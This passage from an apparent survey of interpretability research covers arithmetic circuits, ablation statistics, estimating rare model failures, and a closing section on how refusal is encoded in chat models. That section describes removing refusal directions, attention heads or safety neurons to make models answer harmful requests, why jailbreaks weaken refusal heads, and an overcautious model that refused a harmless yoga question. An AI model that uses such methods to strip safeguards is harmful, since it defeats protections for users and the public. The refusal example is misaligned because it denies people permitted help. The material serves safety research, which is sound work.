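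Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, which they call heuristics. For example, one neuron is active in subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to patterns such as an even first number. Several rules can together identify an answer such as 158. If one raises the logits of numbers from 150 to 180 and another raises the logits of numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both, and further rules can separate those.

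Removing all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The other heuristics could often still produce the right answer. Removing several types at once lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the heuristics relevant to each prompt, reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

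The model's mistakes also depended on the neurons' total contribution. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons on average, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct number. A list of the strongest neurons would not have explained why the model made these mistakes.

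The heuristics may be parts of a simpler mechanism. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) explains the same ability with periodic features, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, for instance. Such a feature can represent a number as an angle on a circle:

angle = 360° × (number / period)

On a circle with a period of 10, the number 22 is at an angle of 792°, which is two full turns plus 72°. The numbers 2, 12 and 32 are at the same position, so this circle represents the last digit. Circles with longer periods distinguish these numbers.

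In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that compute these angles. They make up about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons and fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds an arrow to the circle for its group, and the arrows together point to the angle of the sum. Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero instead reduced it to 86%.

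Most of the missing nine points came from sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods, so the remainder here probably contains more of the same mechanism. It also contains other steps, because the test left every other layer intact.

These neurons are also general-purpose. To answer "What month is six months after August?", the model uses them to add 6 and 8, and later layers convert 14 to February.

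The two accounts can describe the same neuron. A neuron that responds to a particular last digit fits Nikankin and colleagues' definition of a heuristic, and it can also be one of several neurons that encode an angle. Ameisen and colleagues found features of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, along with connections between them. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 activates features for sums that end in 5. But some of the important features they found, such as one for numbers starting with 95, aren't periodic. The circles probably account for much of addition, but not for all the heuristics.

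### Ablating random groups

If an effect is spread across thousands of components, testing them one at a time can miss it completely. Suppose a circuit leaves out 10,000 nodes, ablating any one of them lowers the logit difference by 0.0005, and these effects add. Suppose also that each measurement has a standard error of 0.01, however many nodes are ablated. One node's effect is then a twentieth of the standard error, and reducing the standard error to half the size of that effect would take 1,600 times as much data. But ablating 1,000 nodes together has an effect of 0.5, which is 50 times the standard error.

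If half the effects are positive and half are negative, they mostly cancel out:

| Nodes ablated together | Size of effect, all the same sign | Typical size, half positive and half negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0 |

If the nodes' effects had mixed signs, they would cancel, and ablating the whole remainder would suggest that it does nothing. Researchers could still detect the effects by ablating many random groups of 1,000 nodes. The results would have a standard deviation of about 0.018, compared with 0.01 from measurement error alone. They could also sort the nodes by the estimated sign of their effect and ablate each half separately. Each half would have an effect of 2.5 if the sorting were perfect, and a net effect of 0.5 if only 60% of the estimated signs were right.

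Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use random groups to check whether a ranking has missed an important node. Exhaustive testing is out of the question for large models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron nodes, counting each neuron once per token. Their method scores all nodes with an improved version of the gradient estimates described earlier and sets aside the highest-scoring ones, such as the top 1,024. It then patches random subsets of the rest. Each node's estimated effect is

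average effect of subsets that include it − average effect of subsets that don't

For example, if subsets with a node lower the score by 0.52 on average and subsets without it lower the score by 0.50, the node's estimated effect is 0.02. Every subset provides information about every node, so the same measurements can be used to estimate all the effects. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the largest effect in the remainder, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%.

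In one of their examples, this limit came close to the true largest missed effect after relatively few samples. In another, there was no large missed effect, and the limit kept falling as they took more samples. The estimates assume that the effects of individual nodes roughly add up. If two nodes are backups for each other, their effect shows up only in subsets that contain both, which is 1% of subsets when each node is in 10% of them.

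The limit applies to single nodes, so it doesn't rule out a large total effect. If 10,000 nodes each have an effect below 0.001, the effects could still add up to almost 10. To rule out a diffuse contribution, researchers also need to measure the effects of whole groups, as in the table. They should also repeat the ablations on unrelated tasks, since removing a large random group can damage components the network uses for many tasks.

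A single node can also be missed when its own effects cancel. If a node raises the score by 0.2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the others, its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of the gradient estimate for each pair of prompts before averaging. A node's direct effect on the output can also nearly cancel its effect through later layers. If these are +1.00 and −0.92, the total is 0.08, but overestimating the indirect effect by 9% makes the total look like about zero. For two of the neurons that the basic gradient method missed most badly, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total. To find such neurons, Kramár and colleagues repeat the calculation with the gradient through one layer blocked at a time, which disrupts the cancellation.

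### Two readings of a long tail

After researchers have ruled out noise and general machinery, a large part of a behavior may still come from thousands of small effects. The explanation may be unfinished because the researchers chose poor units or stopped too early. Alternatively, the model may produce the behavior by adding up many small effects, in which case no small subgraph could explain it.

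There is good evidence that poor units can create a long tail. Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve of the prompts they studied, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku completes each one with "during". The features also became more specific as the dictionary grew, so a single role can look like many weak contributions. Better units can make the tail disappear. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ablating the roughly 200 neurons in the circuit for verb agreement removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, so the other neurons contributed little on their own. The weight-sparse models described earlier also suggest that training affects how widely a model spreads a computation.

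Part of the evidence for the second reading is the nonlinear error that larger autoencoders failed to reduce. That error might still have a compact description of another kind, but adding more features of the same type doesn't seem to reveal it. Shabalin and Piotrowski also acknowledge that they have no way to interpret diffuse combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons. In arithmetic, even a successful circuit contained 3,200 neurons per operation, which is a small share of the model but far too many to understand one by one.

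The arithmetic example also suggests that an explanation can be compact even if none of its paths is strong. "These neurons add up to an angle that represents the last digit" describes what a group does together, which a ranking of its members would not show. Such a description is more than a convenient label if it predicts what happens when part of the group is removed. Feucht and colleagues tested this with the two neurons that represent whether a sum is odd or even. Removing them should make neighboring answers harder to tell apart, and on the months task it did shift probability from the right month to the months next to it. For ordinary text, the slow gains of s-Trace beyond about 60% of the probability mass could mean that the late edges form groups like this or that they don't. Similar tests on groups of those edges could help to decide.

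## Why rare failures can escape an explanation of average behavior

A path can have a small average effect because it is weak on every input, like the diffuse contributions in the previous section, or because it is strong but almost never active. For example, a path that adds 0.001 to the output on every input has the same average effect as a path that adds 10 on one input in 10,000. Removing the first path makes almost no difference to any answer, but removing the second can completely change the answer on the inputs that activate it.

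Failures can be rare in two ways. A model may fail reliably, but only on a small share of inputs, such as prompts that contain an unusual phrase. It may also have a tiny chance of giving a harmful answer to an ordinary prompt, because it usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, treat these as different problems because the randomness comes from the input in the first and from the output in the second. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) keeps the prompt fixed to study rare outputs separately. A rare output doesn't require a rarely active path, because the paths that give a token a one-in-a-million probability may be active every time the model reads the prompt.

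### The argument from averages

The argument that circuits can miss failures on rare inputs has four premises:

1. Researchers rank paths by their average effect on a chosen set of inputs.
2. The path behind a rare failure has a low average effect because it is almost always inactive.
3. A cutoff on the ranking removes this path from the circuit.
4. Tests of average faithfulness don't reveal that it is missing.

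Suppose one path acts on one input in 10,000 with an effect of 10, and another acts on every input with an effect of 0.01. The rare path's average effect is 0.001, so a cutoff of 0.005 on average effect drops it and keeps the steady path, even though the rare path is 1,000 times stronger when it acts.

Most circuit searches rank paths by their average effects, although attribution graphs describe a single prompt. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Kramár and colleagues do, stops positive and negative effects from canceling, but a rarely active path can still have a low average. The score also depends on which prompts are sampled. A sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing none that activate the rare path, in which case the path scores zero. If the sample contains exactly one, the path scores 0.01 and ties with the steady path.

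Some rare failures happen when a strong path processes an unusual input, so a rare failure may not have its own, mostly inactive path. For example, the bracket circuit in the weight-sparse models averages a signal over all the previous tokens, and Gao and colleagues used this to predict mistakes on very long lists. An explanation of average behavior can predict such failures, but it is more likely to miss a failure that depends on a mechanism ordinary inputs don't activate, such as a special response to one phrase.

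When paths are ranked by their average effect, the cutoff removes the rare path. Ranking them by their largest effect on any prompt would put it near the top, but only if the sample includes a prompt that activates it. A faithfulness test is more likely to reveal the loss if it reports the worst cases as well as the average.

Researchers can still make a graph for the prompt on which the model failed. This is a good way to investigate a reported failure, because a path with an effect of 10 would stand out in that graph, but researchers must already have the prompt.

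Even when researchers have a prompt that triggers a rare failure, they may not have the features needed to explain it. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, points out that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the data used to train a sparse autoencoder probably contains none. It gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which could be informative about the risk of a catastrophe but almost useless for modeling typical inputs. The autoencoder might therefore never learn this feature, and the important path might then run through an error node.

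To explain a rare output, the graph must also be built for the token in that output. A graph that explains the most likely answer may not show what gives a harmful answer its small probability.

### What a good score still allows

Suppose that a circuit's error on each input is between 0 and 1, and its average error is 0.001. The circuit could then fail completely on one input in 1,000 and be perfect on all the others. More generally, if the average error is ε,

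share of inputs with an error of at least t ≤ ε/t

With ε = 0.001, up to one input in 500 can have an error of 0.5 or more.

A circuit can also miss rare outputs even when its output distribution closely matches the model's. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.01, the model might give a harmful token a probability of one in a million while the circuit gives it a probability of almost zero. That difference accounts for only about a ten-thousandth of the total distance.

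KL divergence is only slightly more sensitive to rare failures. If the circuit lowers a token's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion, the divergence rises by only about 0.00001. Yet a one-in-a-million chance at every token of a 1,000-token answer would affect about one answer in 1,000.

Testing the full model has limits too. If it fails with probability p on each independent test, then

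chance of no failures in n tests = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on about 0.03% of inputs has a 5% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure, so passing them all rules out only higher failure rates with 95% confidence. A rate just below that would still produce almost 300 failures in a million uses. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to inputs like those tested, and people who want the model to fail will choose different ones.

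### Looking for the worst cases

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, examined the worst cases for three published circuits. Two were the name and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and the other was the circuit for completing descriptions of Python functions in a four-layer model.

For each task, the researchers paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, making a million pairs for resample ablation. They measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's output for every pair, then looked at the highest values.

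In their main test, the replacement activity for a prompt could come from any prompt, so a sentence about a necklace and a restaurant might get activity from one about a drink and a garden. The name circuit had a median divergence of 5.12, so it did badly on typical pairs as well as rare ones. The researchers argue that this test is fair because the published explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on the object or the place.

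They also tested a million pairs matched in the same way as in the original datasets. For the name task, both sentences then had the same object and place. The divergences were much lower on average, but two of the circuits still had very bad worst cases:

| KL divergence, matched pairs | Names | Greater-than | Python descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.59 | 0.08 | 1.38 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 0.33 | 4.57 |
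| 99.9th percentile | 3.85 | 0.46 | 6.06 |
| 99.99th percentile | 5.34 | 0.54 | 7.33 |
| Worst pair | 8.83 | 0.60 | 9.97 |

The name circuit's divergence on its worst pair was more than 15 standard deviations above the average. If the full model is nearly certain of its answer, a divergence of 8.83 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 0.00015.

The prompts that caused these failures look harmless. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The full model predicted "Stephen", but the circuit confidently predicted "Jacob". In the test with unrestricted replacements, the circuit did especially badly on sentences about a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may become active only when a romantic object appears. That would fit the argument from averages, but they didn't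 identify any such components. These objects also weren't rare in the data, which had only eight objects.

Some failures probably came from the replacement activity. Seven of the ten worst unrestricted pairs for the Python task used the same replacement prompt, which had a parameter called "file". The circuit predicted "file" each time, although the word wasn't in the original prompt. This shows that edges outside the circuit can carry information about the answer, but the model might never behave this way in normal use.

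The greater-than circuit was much more robust. Even on its ten worst unrestricted pairs, its top answer matched the full model's. The divergence was highest when the prompt had a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, and the replacement had a year ending in 01, which makes almost every answer valid.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how much data such a test needs. With 1,049 independent pairs, the sixth-highest divergence is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236 pairs. The inputs beyond that percentile could still have any divergence at all. The method also relies on random sampling, and the main test had only 1,000 different prompts per task, so it would almost certainly miss a kind of prompt that occurs once in a million.

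### When the model is wrong and the circuit is right

In most of the worst cases listed for the name task, the model was right and the circuit was wrong. A circuit that gives the right answer when the model fails is more worrying for safety, because it can't explain the failure.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in the hand-built name circuit described earlier and in name circuits from three automated methods. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Under mean ablation, these circuits reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors.

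Rarity can't be the only reason circuits often fail to reproduce a model's errors. In a circuit search on hard school science questions, Gemma-2 was wrong on 38% of the questions. Even so, a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors. On the name task, giving errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

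Errors may also be harder to reproduce because they are often close decisions, which a small disturbance can flip. On the hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1's edges reproduced 54.9% of the errors but only 46.7% of the correct answers that were equally close. On the name task, however, the circuits still reproduced errors less well than equally close correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the hand-built name circuit was missing by adding attention heads at particular token positions. They chose additions that would reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers. On 26,000 new prompts, 63 additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

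The object in the sentence could determine which name the model chose, although the published explanation gave it no role. For the 137 newly reproduced errors, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object's position with information from a sentence about a snack. This restored the correct name in 107 cases. Much of the effect went through heads already in the circuit, which normally stop the model from choosing the repeated name.

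These results support a modified version of the argument from averages. The omitted heads have little effect on the average score, but they can determine the answer on a small share of prompts by changing the input to strong paths. The researchers could find these heads because they had many errors to study, but they would have had none if the failure occurred once in a billion prompts.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

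It is sometimes possible to estimate how likely a failure is without waiting for it to happen. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low probability estimation. Given a model M and a distribution D of inputs, the task is to estimate

Pr(M(x) has the unwanted property), for x drawn from D

If the probability of failure is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs will almost always contain no failures, whether that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

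Wu and Hilton tested four methods on models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when a chosen token had the highest logit. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method roughly 65,000 runs.

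Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a new distribution q that makes the failure more common than under the original distribution p, then correct for the change:

estimate = average over x from q of p(x)/q(x) × (1 if the model fails on x, otherwise 0)

For example, suppose only one prompt causes the failure, and its original probability is one in a million. If half the samples from q are this prompt, each occurrence counts as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. Averaging over all the samples gives the correct probability of 0.000001. One of the two methods uses gradients to favor individual tokens that raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

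The remaining methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the model's final activation vector on each of n inputs and splits each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. It then combines every such part with every remainder, which gives n² artificial vectors, or about 4.3 billion in this experiment. QLD's estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target token, and it is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

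If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

r − ln(r) − 1

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate. The last column below gives a typical factor by which the estimates were wrong, calculated from the average squared error of the logarithm, which Wu and Hilton also report.

| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
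|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | factor of 14 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | factor of 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, single tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | factor of 5 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. In the four-layer model, the random walk's loss was 44% lower than that of a constant guess, which stands in for ordinary sampling, while QLD's was 18% lower. Wu and Hilton think the random walk does better in larger models because those models respond more to combinations of tokens.

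The results are better than the methods could achieve in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. In a real application, nobody would know these probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million could become six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activity vectors that came closest to producing the target and varies them before continuing.

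When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat QLD in the one- and four-layer models and tied with it in the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Safety auditors might reasonably prefer this bias, even though it leads to more false alarms.

A developer could block a single bad token, but a harmful answer usually consists of many tokens, so newer methods estimate the probability of whole answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a copy of the model steered toward the unwanted behavior, then corrects for the steering. In tests of hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on harmless questions, this was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and the advantage was largest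 for the rarer behavior. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged but devotes more of its sampling to partial answers that seem to be heading toward the rare event, based on the model's internal activity. These methods estimate how often a failure occurs, but researchers would still need to trace the sampled answers to learn which paths cause it.

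### Estimates from a model's structure

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. We can still easily estimate the probability of any particular output by treating the hash as random.

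The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked, wants to make such estimates for neural networks in general. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the potential benefit with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions are all true. If each has a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about 3 million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

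This example depends on the conditions being independent. If one rare phrase triggered all three, the catastrophe would have a probability of one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. An explanation of the model would have to include that shared cause.

The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure rather than generalize from samples. The explanation could be as large as the network and impossible for a person to understand, so finding one is a very different goal from finding a small circuit that people can read.

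Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents an algorithm that can estimate the probability of rare outputs without running the network. So far, it covers a simple type of network, made only of MLP layers with random weights and no training. The algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs, including averages, variances and higher-order correlations, and calculates how each layer changes it. With about as much computation as N random samples would take, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. For probabilities that small, N random samples would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

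The method relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, correlations that the algorithm ignores can become important, and the center hasn't yet extended the method to such networks. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the center's executive director estimates about a 10% chance that it will reach its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses human researchers.

### Proofs from explanations

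Estimates can be wrong, and for some failures only a proof would be reassuring. The Alignment Research Center has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which proves mathematically how a system behaves.

The most direct proof would be to run the model on every possible input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. An explanation could make the proof much shorter. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is the sum of a contribution from the circuit and one from the remainder. If the circuit contributes at least 3 on every input, and the remainder never subtracts more than 2, the model is always right. If the explanation is good enough to prove both limits, nobody has to check the inputs one by one.

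A proof like this accounts for rare paths because its limit must hold for every input. If an edge in the remainder could subtract 10 on even one input, the limit of 2 would be false, however small the edge's average effect.

Many small contributions are a bigger obstacle to proofs than to tests of average behavior. Suppose the remainder has 10,000 edges and the best provable limit on each one's contribution is 0.001 in either direction. Together, they could subtract up to 10, so the proof fails. If their signs were random and independent, the total would typically be only about 0.1, and the remainder would look harmless in almost any test. To complete the proof, researchers would need tighter limits on the edges or an explanation of why they can't all push in the same direction. For a real transformer, they would also need limits on how its nonlinear parts respond.

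The center's estimates avoid this difficulty by assuming that quantities are independent unless the explanation gives a reason to think they aren't. This makes them far easier to produce than proofs, but they could miss an unusual input that makes thousands of small effects act in the same direction.

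## Evidence from safety-relevant behavior

The omitted paths may matter in practice when the behavior is a safeguard. The most studied safeguard is refusal, in which a chat model declines a request, such as one for help with a crime. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and some users try to get around this training with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. Developers could monitor a small part of the model if it produced every refusal, but if refusals have several sources, a study that found one of them might reveal little about when the others fail.

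Studies of refusal usually call a component necessary if the model stops refusing without it, and sufficient if activating it makes the model refuse. This kind of sufficiency is weaker than faithfulness, because the rest of the model keeps running when researchers activate the component.

### A single direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the residual stream that seemed to control refusal. Removing the activity along this direction made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding activity made them refuse harmless requests too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers concluded that the direction was necessary and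 sufficient for refusal.

Further tests by the same researchers show that whether the direction is necessary depends on the input. On 159 other harmful requests, they removed the direction and tested each model with and without its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 63% without the system prompt but only 4% with it, so when the prompt was present, something other than the direction kept most of its answers harmless. For Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference (79% without it and 78% with it).

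A direction also differs from a path because every attention head and MLP layer can add to it, much as many neurons add to the angle that represents a sum. Finding the refusal direction shows that much of the decision to refuse passes through it, but many paths could lead there.

### Several directions and kinds of refusal

Later studies found more than one such direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to find sets of up to five perpendicular directions in every model they tested. Any combination of the directions in a set with non-negative weights also controlled refusal. Removing one direction sometimes weakened another in later layers, even though the two were perpendicular, so they also looked for directions that kept their strength when the others were absent, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B,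 removing four or more of them together had a larger effect than removing the original direction.

This is good evidence that one direction doesn't account for all refusals. It is less clear whether the model normally uses each of the new directions, because gradient descent can find directions that control a model but play no part in its ordinary behavior. Wollschläger and colleagues confirmed that text alone could weaken one of the directions, but they used text optimized for that purpose.

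*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models, including safety refusals and replies to requests that were too vague, needed abilities the model lacked, or treated it as a human. Each kind had its own direction, and most pairs of directions were only moderately similar (cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6).

Adding any one of these directions usually made the model refuse almost all of the test prompts, both the 100 it should refuse and the 100 it should answer. Each direction was therefore sufficient to cause refusal, but the model's refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful.

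Removing the directions revealed larger differences. The table gives the share of refusals that disappeared in a pool containing all the kinds of request.

| Source of the removed direction | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Requests for help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Requests that treat the model as human | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
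| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Removing the direction for general safety refusals suppressed most refusals of the safety type but had little effect on this pool. Removing the mixed direction suppressed many more of the pool's refusals, which suggests that the 11 kinds share a large common part. Between 13% and 31% of refusals still remained. Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern in the features from sparse autoencoders. Many kinds of refusal share a small core of features, and a longer tail of features is specific to particular subjects or styles, such as legal disclaimers. An explanation that kept only the core might predict whether the model refuses but would miss much of what distinguishes one refusal from another.

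Repetitive training data may partly explain the concentration. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces the refusal direction in OLMo-2, a one-billion-parameter model, to the first few words of the refusals in its training examples. When these openings varied more, refusal could spread over more directions, and removing one could have less effect. So a change in training data could make an explanation less complete even if the model refused the same requests.

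### The layers that produce the direction

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, asked which parts of a model write the refusal direction into the residual stream. They considered the embedding and all attention and MLP layers before the point where removing the direction had the greatest effect. They then looked for a smaller set of these components where removing the direction from just their outputs would work about as well.

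| Model | Components in the set | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 88% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 | 97% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 | 91% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 101% |

Removing the direction from the other components instead had almost no effect in Gemma (1.6%) and Phi-4 (3.3%). It had a larger effect in Mistral (17.8%) and Qwen (34.6%), so refusal seems more redundant in those models. All these results come from 512 harmful prompts that the researchers had not used in the search.

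Siu and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction is not diffuse. That fairly describes how it is distributed across layers, but the sets their search found contain 28% to 48% of the candidates, and each candidate is a whole layer with many heads or thousands of neurons. By comparison, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for subject-verb agreement when attention was left intact. The search also didn't guarantee the smallest possible set, although 8 to 12 components remained when the researchers randomized how it broke ties.

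Here, "sufficient" means that each set is enough to reproduce the effect of an intervention that suppresses refusal. This shows that the model needs these components' contributions, at least jointly, to refuse, but not that the components could produce refusals without the rest of the model.

### Heads and neurons

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked attention heads by their contribution to the refusal direction, separately for each of 50 harmful prompts. Ablating a moderate number of the highest-ranked heads greatly increased the rate of harmful answers. In one example, ablating 50 of Llama-3's 1,024 heads (about 5%) made it answer a request it had previously refused.

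Such large ablations can also damage the model in general. With around 200 heads removed, the outputs became very short or incoherent. Qwen increasingly replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant, and did so on 46% of prompts at that level. If these replies were counted as harmless answers, the safeguard would seem to have returned.

The same heads may help explain why jailbreaks work. In Llama-2, the combined contribution of the eight most important heads was lower on jailbreak prompts than on plain versions of the same requests. The strongest paths behind ordinary refusals are therefore weaker on the inputs where refusal fails. Huang and colleagues responded by training models with randomly chosen heads switched off, which spread the safeguard over more heads and made the models harder to jailbreak. It probably also made refusal harder to explain with a small circuit.

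Some attention heads suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Removing a small share of the heads that suppressed refusal reduced the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%. A circuit made only of parts that promote refusal would therefore predict more refusals than these models give.

Estimates of the number of neurons involved range from dozens to thousands, partly because researchers have asked different questions. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) tested whether a subset of neurons was sufficient to reproduce the effect of a final stage of safety training. It copied those neurons' activity from safety-trained models into versions that had not yet had this training, leaving the rest of each model intact. Copying the activity of about 20,000 neurons, or 2.9% to 5.7% of the total, recovered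 over 90% of the safety that the training had added. Random neurons from the same layers recovered significantly less.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, found much smaller groups of safety neurons in ten models that accept both text and images. They counted a neuron only if ablating it alone reduced the probability of starting a refusal significantly more than ablating control neurons did. Between 48 and 130 neurons per model met this criterion, roughly 0.01% of the total. This test can easily miss thousands of neurons whose individual effects are too weak to detect, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

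Ablating the whole group lowered refusal of new harmful requests from the same sources by 9 to 33 percentage points. On a separate dataset, refusal fell by 2 to 21 points. In a larger test of direct harmful requests, alone or with various images, the drop averaged 43 points but ranged from 8 to 87 across the models. These neurons are therefore necessary for most refusals in some models, while in others the remaining neurons can produce nearly all of them. General ability hardly changed, so the drop in refusals was probably not just a result of general damage to the models.

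Part of the effect may also be a change in wording. In some models, ablation mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot", while a judge model still classified many of the answers as refusals. Searching only for such phrases would have overestimated how much these neurons control the decision to refuse.

### When the search finds almost nothing

Li and colleagues repeated the search with harmful images and a neutral question, so that any refusal had to depend on the image. They found at most nine neurons in any model. Ablating these neurons reduced refusal of similar images by a median of 17 points but had no consistent effect on refusal of images from other sources.

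The clearest case is Gemma 4 31B, which refused more than 90% of the image prompts in the search even though no neuron passed the test. The group of neurons found with text explains some of these refusals, since ablating them lowered the model's refusal of harmful images by 26 points on another test. The rest may come from many weak effects or from combinations that a search of single neurons can't detect.

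The researchers also removed whole directions at one layer of each model. In Qwen2.5-VL, the effect on refusal of images kept growing up to 50 directions, which lowered refusals by 53 points. The effect on refusal of text nearly leveled off after five directions, which the researchers take as a sign that text refusal is concentrated. However, removing even 100 directions lowered text refusal by only seven points, so the test hardly affected the behavior it was meant to locate. The difference in neuron counts is more convincing evidence.

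### Backups for refusal

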